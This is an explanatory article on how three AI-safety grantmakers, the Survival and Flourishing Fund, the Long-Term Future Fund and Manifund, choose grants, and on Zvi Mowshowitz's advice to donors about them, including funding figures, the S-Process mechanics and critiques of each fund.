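# The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund: who runs them and what Zvi Mowshowitz advises donors

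## The case for and against giving through a regranter

A regranter is an organisation or person that receives money from donors and grants it to others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund are regranters that mainly support work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, above all the risk of human extinction. A panel that changes from round to round picks the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, a standing committee picks the Long-Term Future Fund's, and individuals with their own budgets pick Manifund's.

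*The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses all three. Mowshowitz writes about AI on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* and leads Balsa Research, a small American policy charity. His guide covers dozens of organisations for readers deciding where to donate, and he revised it a year later as *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. There is no 2026 edition because he did not have time to update the list, as he explained on 1 December in *Giving Tuesday* (2026), where he offered a letter with his current picks instead.

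Every entry in the guides has the same labels. "Focus" describes the work in a line. "Leader" names a person, partly so that donors can check they have the right organisation, since many of the names are confusing. "Funding Needed" is low if about $250,000 could cover everything the organisation can use, medium up to about $2 million, and high above that. A reader objected under the 2025 post that a tiny charity about to close would count as "low". "Confidence Level" reflects both how much Mowshowitz knows about the organisation and what he thinks of it. A high rating means he has enough information to be confident the organisation is at least a good pick, and even a low rating counts as praise.

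### From too few applications to too little money

Much of the material comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Mowshowitz served in 2021, 2024 and 2025 as a Recommender, someone who joins for one round to judge applications and say how much each deserves. In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth supporting. By 2024, he wrote, there were more than twice as many, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. In 2025 there were even more good applications, and many of the organisations were growing beyond what the round could support.

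Benjamin Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, gave a similar account of the 2024 round, in which he was also a Recommender. The fund had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million but gave over $19 million, and Todd still saw gaps. The two men read the same applications, so their agreement about quality is weaker evidence than it looks, but the fund did give more than it had planned.

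Todd also noted that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, and the "rationality community" around the web forum LessWrong. He guessed that organisations in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that in the 2024 round they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. Some of the good work that Mowshowitz found in abundance therefore needed money because it had lost, or never had, its most likely backer, which has little to do with its quality.

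### What regranting is, and what it is not

Donors can choose a charity themselves, with or without an adviser's help, or give to a regranter. An adviser gives donors better information but leaves the choice to them. The Effective Institutions Project advises several major donors, and Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview also acts as a regranter for money that donors put into its own funds. Donors who use a regranter decide only whose judgement to rely on. Mowshowitz prefers that donors do their own research. He suggests advisers for people who are short of time, and regranters for people who are short of time or actively want someone else to decide.

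With an unconditional grant to an individual, the donor picks a person they already know and trust, and that person spends the money on whatever work seems best to them rather than passing it on. Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about these grants because he thinks applying for money does lasting harm to applicants. In his view, people who must justify their existence to funders every year learn to prefer "legible" work, whose value outsiders can easily see and check, even where less legible work would be better. His main evidence is his own case, in which anonymous benefactors pay him to write and never try to steer him, and he feels no pressure to make the work legible to them. He adds, without arguing the point, that the same pressure is doing huge damage to academic science. He would also like donors to make a habit of "retrospective funding", which rewards people for what they have already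 done.

### The argument for delegating

The case for regranters starts with donors making what Mowshowitz calls a "low effort" donation. If such a donor trusts someone who shares their values and will put more work into the choice, the money should do more good in that person's hands. Shared values matter a great deal because Mowshowitz tells readers in the same guide not to let anyone, including him, decide for them what is important or which strategies are promising.

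Regranters can make small, well-aimed grants. A charity with a few staff cannot assess hundreds of requests for $20,000 on behalf of one donor, and a very large foundation has larger priorities. Todd similarly argued that Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, was large and short of staff, so it could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. To reach such projects, he suggested topping up Manifund's regranting programme or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off of the Long-Term Future Fund. Not every regranter has this advantage, though. Mowshowitz says the Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot handle small sums efficiently.

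Regranters also save the donor time. Mowshowitz wants people to research more when a gift is substantial for them, but he does not want the research to stop anyone from giving a little. For a small donor, a better choice of charity may not be worth an afternoon of research.

The 2024 guide gave only those two advantages. In 2025 Mowshowitz added that a regranter keeps other people from pitching to the donor. A person known to give away money can no longer be sure why anyone is talking to them, and he thinks this can endanger friendships and make honest information harder to get. He notes that Jaan Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely for this reason. The benefit is greater for wealthier and more visible donors, since few fundraisers approach someone who gives $500 a year.

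### The argument against

However, before Mowshowitz names any charities, he advises donors to use their local knowledge. A donor who knows of someone doing excellent work, from information that big funders lack, can fund something that might not otherwise happen. The gift is also a signal to others that the work deserves a look. He thinks the harder a project is to fit into large donors' mission statements and formulas, the more eager an informed donor should be to fund it.

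The reasoning behind this rests on adverse selection, meaning that the opportunities still unfunded tend to be those that informed funders passed over. Large funders search for projects whose merits they can see and fund the best of them. A newcomer who then looks for visible projects in need of money is choosing from what remains, and so should expect the average one to be worse than it appears. A donor can avoid this problem by knowing why others did not give. If they never heard of the project, its lack of funding is not evidence against it.

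Professional grantmakers face the same difficulty. A 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, calls adverse selection a real problem and says that part of a grantmaker's job is to work out whether earlier funders had good reasons to decline. But it also says that philanthropy is far from an efficient market and that many good projects go unnoticed. It cites two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other job offers in hand. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave them seed money for a new organisation, and one of its staff thought that a slower response would probably have lost them. On this evidence, donors have reason to ask questions about an unfunded project, but adverse selection alone is a poor reason to reject it.

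The last objection is Mowshowitz's worry that donors outsource too many decisions to large organisations, including those of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He writes that money given directly to large foundations "will often get captured", but he doesn't define capture or give an example. He comes closest when he discusses Longview, which he fears is pulled towards central and legible projects, a fault he calls common among such services.

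### Do the two sets of advice fit together?

The advice to use local knowledge and the advice to give through a regranter are mostly compatible, because they address people in different positions. Donors with good local knowledge should use it. For donors without any, the alternative to a regranter is picking a charity from a public list, where adverse selection does the most harm. Mowshowitz also encourages donors to compare notes with individuals they trust, especially people who work at AI companies. This is consistent with his warnings about institutions, because he objects far more to handing decisions over to an institution than to borrowing another person's judgement.

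A regranter that chooses from written applications and has to defend its choices may still favour legible work, just as a large foundation does. In that case, the donor's money goes to projects from the same pool, where many of the best opportunities have already been funded. Delegation avoids this problem only if the regranter has its own local knowledge and is free to act on it. Checking this takes effort, which the low-effort donor hoped to avoid.

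The worry about leftovers also conflicts somewhat with Mowshowitz's advice not to think purely on the margin, that is, not to ask only what one more dollar would do. If every donor waits to be the funder of last resort, charities learn to put their most valuable projects at risk, and those that run lean lose out. A donor who accepts this can give to a well-known charity that others already support, since even modest overfunding spares its staff some fundraising. Adverse selection then matters less, because the donor is no longer looking for funding gaps.

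Mowshowitz has followed the same logic himself. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds he quickly decided to recommend nothing for regranters. He already had a large set of applications and more good charities than he could support, so he saw no reason to fund another organisation to repeat the work or to expect it to do better. He calls regranters clearly wrong choices from inside the Survival and Flourishing Fund but reasonable ones for outsiders who do not want to do extensive research, especially if they are giving small amounts. In 2021, because he had more money than excellent places to put it, he solicited an application from Emergent Ventures India, a programme of very small grants to individuals, and gave it a grant.

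### The limits of the guides

Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours on the 2024 and 2025 rounds but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. He relied on rules of thumb, and he asks readers to assume that most organisations got less attention than a large donation warrants. Some of his most favourable comments rest on private information. For example, he says he confirmed that the Effective Institutions Project helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he cannot give the details, so donors have to take his word for it.

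The lists also leave out Mowshowitz's negative judgements. He omits, without comment, organisations that he considers a poor use of further money within their own field, as well as those that his full opinion would not help. Others are missing because they asked to be, or because he had no time or had never heard of them. Although a donor can learn something from an entry, an organisation's absence is almost uninformative because it could have any of these causes.

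Mowshowitz discloses ties to several of the organisations he recommends. Both guides list Balsa Research, his own charity, first and his blog second. His top choice overall in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, where his writing appears. He also sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which was once Lightcone's parent organisation. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which he also lists, helps channel funding to him. He is involved with two of the regranters as well, having taken part in three rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and received a budget to distribute from Manifund. He invites readers to add to that budget.

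### The money in the field

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and that all philanthropic funding for the field up to the middle of 2026 came to less than $5 billion. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and gave it the 2025 figure privately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, at $19 million, was small compared with Coefficient Giving's spending.

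Critics of the field object that so few people fund it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strictly regulating or halting advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, took up her research.

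Supporters of the field do not dispute that its funding is concentrated. Todd, who wants more money for AI safety, said many charities got 80% of their funds from one donor, which he called an extreme degree of centralisation. The map shows who funds the groups, which leaves open whether they are right about AI but matters when choosing a regranter. Tallinn is the chief source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, so a charity that moves from Coefficient Giving to that fund changes funders but stays within the circle that Weiss-Blatt describes.

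The number of donors may soon grow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied the next wave of money to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The researcher Nan Ransohoff, whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year once both companies are listed. That estimate covers all causes, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get.

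The money is also not certain to arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI. If so, a crash would hurt existing donors as well as new ones.

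If the money does come, there will be too few people to judge where it should go. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely report that the size of their staff limits how much they give, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise probably go unspent for another year. This shortage strengthens the case for relying on a regranter's judgement. A donor can also ask any regranter whether it is short of money or staff time, because one that already has more money than its staff can assess how to spend will do little with another donation.

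## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: Jaan Tallinn and a changing panel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs one or two grant rounds in most years to distribute money from wealthy donors, whom its organisers call Funders. Some earlier rounds had several Funders, but Jaan Tallinn was the only one in 2025. Mowshowitz lists Tallinn and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, as the fund's leaders. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software. Work with Critch and that company later contributed to Lightcone Commons, another grantmaking platform.

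Mowshowitz says the fund protects Tallinn from fundraisers because Tallinn can truthfully tell them that he does not control grant decisions. This works only if they believe him, so it matters how much control he has kept.

Tallinn has kept a good deal of control. He chooses the Recommenders. In 2021 he invited candidates and chose the final group partly at random, aiming for a variety of views and a mix of newcomers and veterans. He publishes his philanthropic priorities to guide them, although they may support work outside these, according to the fund's FAQ as copied by the grant directory Granted AI. He decides how much money each Recommender directs. In 2025 he could also adjust the final sums, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Applicants therefore still have some reason to court him, although a dozen other people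 will judge their applications.

The panel changes, but some Recommenders serve more than once. Twelve served in 2025, and nine let the fund publish their names. Three of the nine (Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman) also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Scott Alexander appears there too, and he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help again in 2026.

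### From application to grant

Applicants fill in one form, open all year, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that one trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks the Speculators. The grant also guarantees a place in the next full round. Without the grant, an applicant gets into the round only if a Recommender asks to see the application, which rarely happens.

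According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. This figure leaves out everyone who asked for a grant and never reached a round, so it is not an approval rate. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) called the requirement a strong filter that greatly raised the quality of the applications Recommenders saw. Speculators also have a reason to choose well, because if the Recommenders later value a grant highly, the Speculator who made it gets the money back, or even more, to grant again.

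In the full round, Recommenders read the applications, question some of the applicants, and hold three or four meetings of three hours each. Each Recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good each additional dollar would do. The value usually falls as the sum grows, because an organisation spends its first money on what matters most. Tallinn fills in the same kind of function for each Recommender, based on how much he values each additional dollar that person directs. The organisers call the method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because the software can simulate what would happen if he trusted one Recommender more and another less.

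The software then allocates the money $1,000 at a time. Recommenders take turns until their budgets run out, and each one's next $1,000 goes to the application where that person values it most, given what the application has already received from everyone. An organisation with a Speculation Grant of $50,000 and a final recommendation of $80,000 gets another $30,000. If the recommendation is lower than the early grant, the organisation keeps the excess. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already been awarded $433,911 when the Recommenders settled on $289,000.

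### Enthusiasm and consensus

A charity gets money when one panel member ranks it near the top of their own list, even if everyone else is lukewarm, because the panel never votes on applications. This example, much simpler than a real round, shows why that matters. Recommenders A and B each direct $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values the first $100,000 given to each of three charities.

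| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommender B | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

If each directs their own share, A funds X and B funds Z. Both like Y, but it gets nothing because neither puts it first. If they pool the $200,000 and follow the average, Y gets the first $100,000. If a second $100,000 to Y would do little good, the rest goes to X, and Z gets nothing, even though B thought a grant to it would be excellent.

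With averaging, a Recommender could gain influence just by writing bigger numbers, a problem that separate budgets avoid. If B doubled every score, B would still choose Z, but the averages for Y and Z would rise to 9 while X stayed at 5, and X would lose its grant.

The fund uses both methods. In addition to the real Recommenders, the software simulates one that directs money according to the average of everyone's functions, weighted so that each person has equal influence. An averaged recommender already existed in 2024, and the 2025 announcement calls it the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It accounted for $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total, so individual Recommenders still decided where most of the money went.

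### The 2025 round

Recommendations in 2025 totalled $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund normally exceeds its estimates. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from 2019 to 2024 was near the middle of its estimate or higher. The 2025 round was larger than any of these, though the two 2023 rounds together totalled about $42 million, including $9.62 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants.

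The Main Track had six Recommenders. The Freedom Track, which focused on preventing concentrations of authority, had three more, and the Fairness Track, which focused on using AI to empower the disempowered, had another three. Every Recommender could fund any eligible application. The table shows how much each track recommended in total and for two organisations whose grants came about in very different ways.

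| Source | Estimate | Total | MIRI | FAR AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0 | $170,000 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | $3.58 million | $0 | $676,000 |
| All | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | $1,607,000 | $919,000 |

The Freedom Track's members were Mowshowitz, Watson and a third person who stayed anonymous. The published figures do not break down the $13.99 million by member. Recommenders do not set their own budgets, so the overrun most likely happened because Tallinn deferred to this track's members far more than the estimate allowed for.

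At least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money must have gone to applications that were not flagged for freedom, because those with that flag, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources combined. Mowshowitz's account of 2024 partly explains this. The organisers told him to give freedom some weight but not to ignore everything else, and he found few applications with a strong argument about freedom. He moved those up his list and otherwise funded what seemed best. He also disliked being cut off from the other nine Recommenders, since three people could not easily divide so many applications.

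The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, resembles charity X in the example. At least one person on one track valued it very highly, but it received nothing from the mean. FAR AI, a research organisation, is closer to charity Y. It received modest sums from the individual tracks and almost three-quarters of its total from the mean.

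Conflicts of interest may also help explain MIRI's small sum from the Main Track. Two of that track's six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Under the rules Mowshowitz described in 2021, Recommenders could not fund organisations with which they had a conflict of interest. That would not explain why the other four members recommended very little for MIRI.

### Matching pledges

Most of the money for both organisations was in matching pledges, which are promises to add money in proportion to what other donors give, up to a limit. These pledges made up $1,392,000 of MIRI's total and $719,000 of FAR AI's. The fund introduced them in 2025, at rates such as 0.5x, 1x and 3x. To claim its whole pledge, MIRI would have to raise $1,392,000 from other donors at a rate of 1x, or $464,000 at 3x.

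Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the round. Applicants could take some or all of their funding as pledges, and the software then raised their evaluations to reflect the outside money they would have to bring in. The organisers hope this will encourage other donors and make charities less dependent on the fund, a reasonable aim in a field where a few people supply most of the money. But the boost probably favours charities that already have donors, because a new or little-known group might not raise the outside money needed to claim its pledge.

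An outside donor's gift brings in extra money from Tallinn only if the charity would not otherwise have raised enough from other people to claim his full matching pledge. A donor can ask the charity what matching rate applies and how much of the pledge is still unclaimed.

### What the process rewards

After the 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, Mowshowitz published a long critique of the incentives it gave applicants. His best-known advice was to ask for a lot of money. Recommenders then described each value curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. By default, the curve fell in a straight line. If a charity could use $100,000, the value of giving it another dollar would therefore have fallen by 80% once it had received $80,000. If it claimed it could use $500,000, the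 value would have fallen by only 16% at the same point, and the software was much more likely to keep allocating money to it. Recommenders could correct for this by hand, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected far too little.

He also thought it helped to fit an existing category of good work, to know insiders without being so close that they had to recuse themselves, and to avoid anything that looked risky. Most of the 2021 money went to organisations with explicit effective altruism branding, although the fund has no formal link to the movement.

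Another complaint was that the software treated a Recommender who thought a project dangerous much like one who thought it mediocre, so one enthusiast could fund a project the rest of the panel opposed. Objectors could only try to persuade or, in an extreme case, issue an ultimatum. Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, and paying first for the projects that most of the panel would fund.

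By 2024 applicants seemed to have learned these lessons. Mowshowitz saw many requests far larger than anything the organisation had ever spent, with clear stories linking the applicant to credible people. He went back over his ratings to reward modest requests and avoid rewarding aggressive ones. Improved software also let Recommenders build a curve from several straight lines, so they could give the first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it almost none. He guessed that asking for more still helped slightly, but said it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

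The organisers had already planned a more flexible curve in 2021, so this change was not simply a response to his critique. The averaged recommender partly matches his idea of first funding what most of the panel supports, but it applies to only a small share of the money.

Mowshowitz's other main worry, that the process favours insiders, remained. Each Recommender in 2024 had well over 100 applications to judge. He read most of them once and moved on, and rarely spent more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone about even the ones he investigated most. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was running a project or vouching for it, or when he could verify a big accomplishment himself. In his essay he asked whether this favours insiders and answered "Oh, hell yes", and he doubted that his attempts to correct for it were enough. He recommends that donors use this kind of local knowledge,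 but the panel has it only about people and projects its members know.

### Tallinn's fears and his investment in Anthropic

Tallinn's giving reflects a belief that advanced AI could end humanity. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers of the fund's 2026 round quoted that statement and added that, if humanity is not careful, AI could replace the human species entirely. Critch has argued that competition among many companies run by AI could gradually push people out of the economy and leave them without the means to survive, even if no single system turned on its makers.

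Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. He has helped finance one of the companies building the most capable AI while paying for much of the work on AI's dangers. People who share his fears might defend the investment because they think a more cautious company at the frontier is better than none, or that the profits will pay for safety work. They might also object that another well-funded competitor pushes every company to move faster.

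The investment also matters to the fund's independence. In 2025 the Recommenders supported METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, with $548,000. Such a group's findings could affect the value of AI companies and therefore, if Chen is right, much of Tallinn's wealth. The panel offers some protection because Tallinn does not choose the grants one by one. But he chooses the panel, and the published table includes any final adjustments he makes in the totals, so outsiders cannot see what he changed.

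### Wider aims for 2026

The fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The three existing tracks were to share $14 million to $28 million of this. The rest was for three new theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Each theme round was to have its own Recommenders and $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money. The organisers scheduled the main recommendations for September and the theme round recommendations for the end of November.

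All three themes have some connection to AI. The organisers think AI could speed up clean energy but also increase the demand for power. They also suggest that how people treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat sentient life later. Self-enhancement, especially of intelligence, is meant to help people keep pace with AI. But the climate and animal rounds are open to work unrelated to AI, so the fund as a whole is now a weaker match for a donor who cares only about AI risk.

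### Mowshowitz's verdict

In 2025 Mowshowitz gave the fund his "high" confidence rating and named it his first choice among regranters for a large sum. He had just taken part in the process he was judging, but he had also seen its faults firsthand. His main reason was that the applicants and Recommenders were already doing the work, and that there were plenty of good places for more money.

The fund does not take ordinary donations. A donor joins as an additional Funder, with at least $250,000, and the fund especially wants American partners who can support political organisations. Mowshowitz thinks the fund is poorly suited to small sums, which affects both small donors and small projects. An individual researcher cannot apply without a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages the money on their behalf.

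By Mowshowitz's own account, the Recommenders were already short of time in 2024, which gives a large donor one reason to hesitate. More money would not by itself give them more time to read. Mowshowitz answers that larger sums would motivate them to work more hours, and that a small part of the new money could pay for help. A prospective Funder could make that help a condition of joining.

Donors with less than $250,000 can still use the panel's judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that went beyond the money Tallinn had provided. Adverse selection is less of a worry with this list than with most unfunded projects, because the Recommenders who allocated Tallinn's money thought these organisations could use more.

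## The Long-Term Future Fund: a standing committee of fund managers

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, mostly to individuals working on existential risk from AI. A typical grant covered someone's living costs for some months while they tested a research idea or retrained for the field. A standing committee of fund managers judged applications year-round. Donors could give far less than the $250,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks for.

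The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) that the managers were stepping back. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Lowe Lundin heads the new fund, which has much the same scope. Donors can no longer follow Mowshowitz's advice on the old fund, but most of his questions about it apply to any committee that makes small grants, and the managers answered some of them in public.

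Both funds belong to EA Funds, a group of four funds for different causes. Since mid-2025 EA Funds has been part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs events, courses and local groups for the movement. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), Parikh and two of the Centre's leaders said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff changed a great deal, and thought the Long-Term Future Fund the most likely case. Parikh later argued that the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build its own reputation under a new name. The old fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, though it mostly supported work on AI. The new fund has a narrower remit and supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

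### From application to decision

The managers rejected some applications at once and assigned each of the others to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the grant went ahead if the average passed a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) gives the threshold as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. It rose because donations fell while applications increased in number and quality. The managers generally did not save money from one year to the next, so a change in donations soon changed the threshold. The parent organisation also checked each recommended grant for legal and other problems.

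Averaging favours projects that several managers like. If the investigator gives a project 5 and two colleagues give it 1, the average is 2.33, which would have passed in early 2022 but not a year later. Three scores of 3 would have passed at any time. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, someone that enthusiastic could have funded the project from a separate budget. Strong objections also count heavily, since two scores of 5 and one of −5 average only 1.67.

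The managers did not rely only on the average. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a disputed grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it, but two managers who examined it in detail were not convinced. Some managers worried that the group was working on too many projects, and that its websites might give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The grant passed a committee vote. The committee generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because the managers expected a few big successes to produce most of the good.

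Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, received $121,575 for a year. A typical video drew between 100,000 and 200,000 views, and the $71,000 he asked for himself was well below what he could have earned elsewhere. But he had gone a year without a new video, and the managers thought his other projects less valuable than the channel. They had been his first significant funder, so they could judge the request against years of results. A panel whose members change each round has less experience with past applicants. But an applicant whom a standing committee misjudges will probably face the same people next time.

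The table compares the payout report by Zhang and colleagues with the previous one, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The first period is five months longer, but the fall in the acceptance rate shows how much harder it became to get a grant.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

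Until 2023 about 40% of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. That year the two organisations separated, partly so that grantees would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The fund's chair stepped down, and *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced that EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy temporarily gave $2 for every $1 from other donors. It also continued to pay EA Funds' running costs.

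### Mowshowitz's doubts and the managers' answers

Mowshowitz gave the fund his "low" confidence rating in both guides and said it could use more than $2 million. He liked the idea of a place where people could ask for modest sums without much trouble, and judging by its list of grants, he thought its hit rate seemed at least decent. But he had several worries about the process. He stressed that he did not know whether it was bad, and he doubted that the managers knew either.

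His first worry was that marginal grants, the ones an extra donation would pay for, might be much less effective than the average grant. Zhang and Parikh had addressed this in 2023. They ranked six months of applications by score, worked out which ones the fund could afford at different funding levels, and blended real applications into fictional examples. The table gives one example of what each level would add.

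| Money for six months | Threshold | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | A highly recommended computer science PhD graduate spends a year looking for new ways in which AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A physics PhD student spends four months moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A team translates a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish ($15,000) |
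| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A computer science PhD graduate whose earlier grant produced no substantial results tries another field of research ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | A PhD student travels to present a paper that the managers do not think is very important ($2,000) |

The examples do get weaker, as Mowshowitz suspected, but they don't show by how much, because the managers scored carefully only near the threshold and did not try to estimate how much good each grant would do per dollar. Zhang returned to the subject in *The grant decision boundary* (2024), a list of recent cases close to the funding threshold. One applicant, who had made more than 50 interviews about emerging technology, asked for $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance.

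Mowshowitz also worried that the process favoured insiders and legible work. In *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024), Zhang argued for continuing to support the fund, writing that it would read any plausible proposal, tolerated more risk to its reputation than most funders, and had paid for some rather odd projects. The fund's habit of backing projects that excite a single manager should also help odd projects. However, in 2023 Zhang described a borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of an Ivy League or similar university who had taken part in effective altruism groups or conferences. An equally able applicant without these credentials would have had more to prove.

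Parikh's closing statement further supports Mowshowitz's worry. Some of the grants Parikh was keenest on, such as those to individuals, to companies, or for work close to politics, brought legal or reputational risks for the Centre. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh gradually began to avoid considering grants the Centre would find hard to handle. The cause differs from the one Mowshowitz had in mind, but the effect is similar, because unusual projects lose out to ones that fit standard procedures. Parikh called this a reasonable trade for the Centre. The new fund can still make such grants, and EA Funds is working on ways to make them easier.

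Mowshowitz also objected to the burden on applicants. According to the fund, an application should take one or two hours to write and between ten minutes and ten hours to evaluate. He pointed out that this leaves out the time needed to form a plan, and that applicants might have to go through the process every year. He was pleased that the fund published reasons not to donate but disliked that this burden was not among them. EA Funds' *Why might some people choose not to donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* lists reasons such as having better information than the managers and preferring options that the funds do not offer. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* now gives only one reason, doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous, so Mowshowitz's complaint still applies.

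Delays probably hurt applicants more than paperwork did, since a researcher who cannot pay rent while waiting may take another job. The median response time was 29 days in the period to April 2023, but one applicant, commenting on the fund's report for that period, *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, wrote that two emails in four months had gone unanswered. The fund apologised in a reply. In 2025 the merger stopped EA Funds from processing new grants for two months. Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that some applicants had waited too long, and Zhang has written that being a grantee was often a poor experience.

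Finally, Mowshowitz wondered how many people took the money without doing the work. The managers' reports describe the results of some grants. A $1,500 grant for computing time led to a published paper on whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team found a way to pick out interpretable features inside language models, although a senior researcher disputed how much this added to similar work at Anthropic. But Zhang chose these grants because they were interesting and warned that they were not typical, so they do not show how often grants produced nothing. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the work of the 38 grantees who asked for anonymity or no public report, and who received about a quarter of the money paid in 2023–24.

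### Who should judge the grants

In 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum investigated whether AI safety grantmakers had any grantmaking experience from outside effective altruism. The critic had run an AI policy advocacy group and complained that funders never told it what results they expected. The critic checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Six people had worked for charities outside effective altruism, one of them as a fundraiser for a decade, but none appeared to have made grants there. Because public profiles can omit jobs, the critic sent the funders a draft a week before publishing it. Several people offered corrections, but these didn't change the conclusion.

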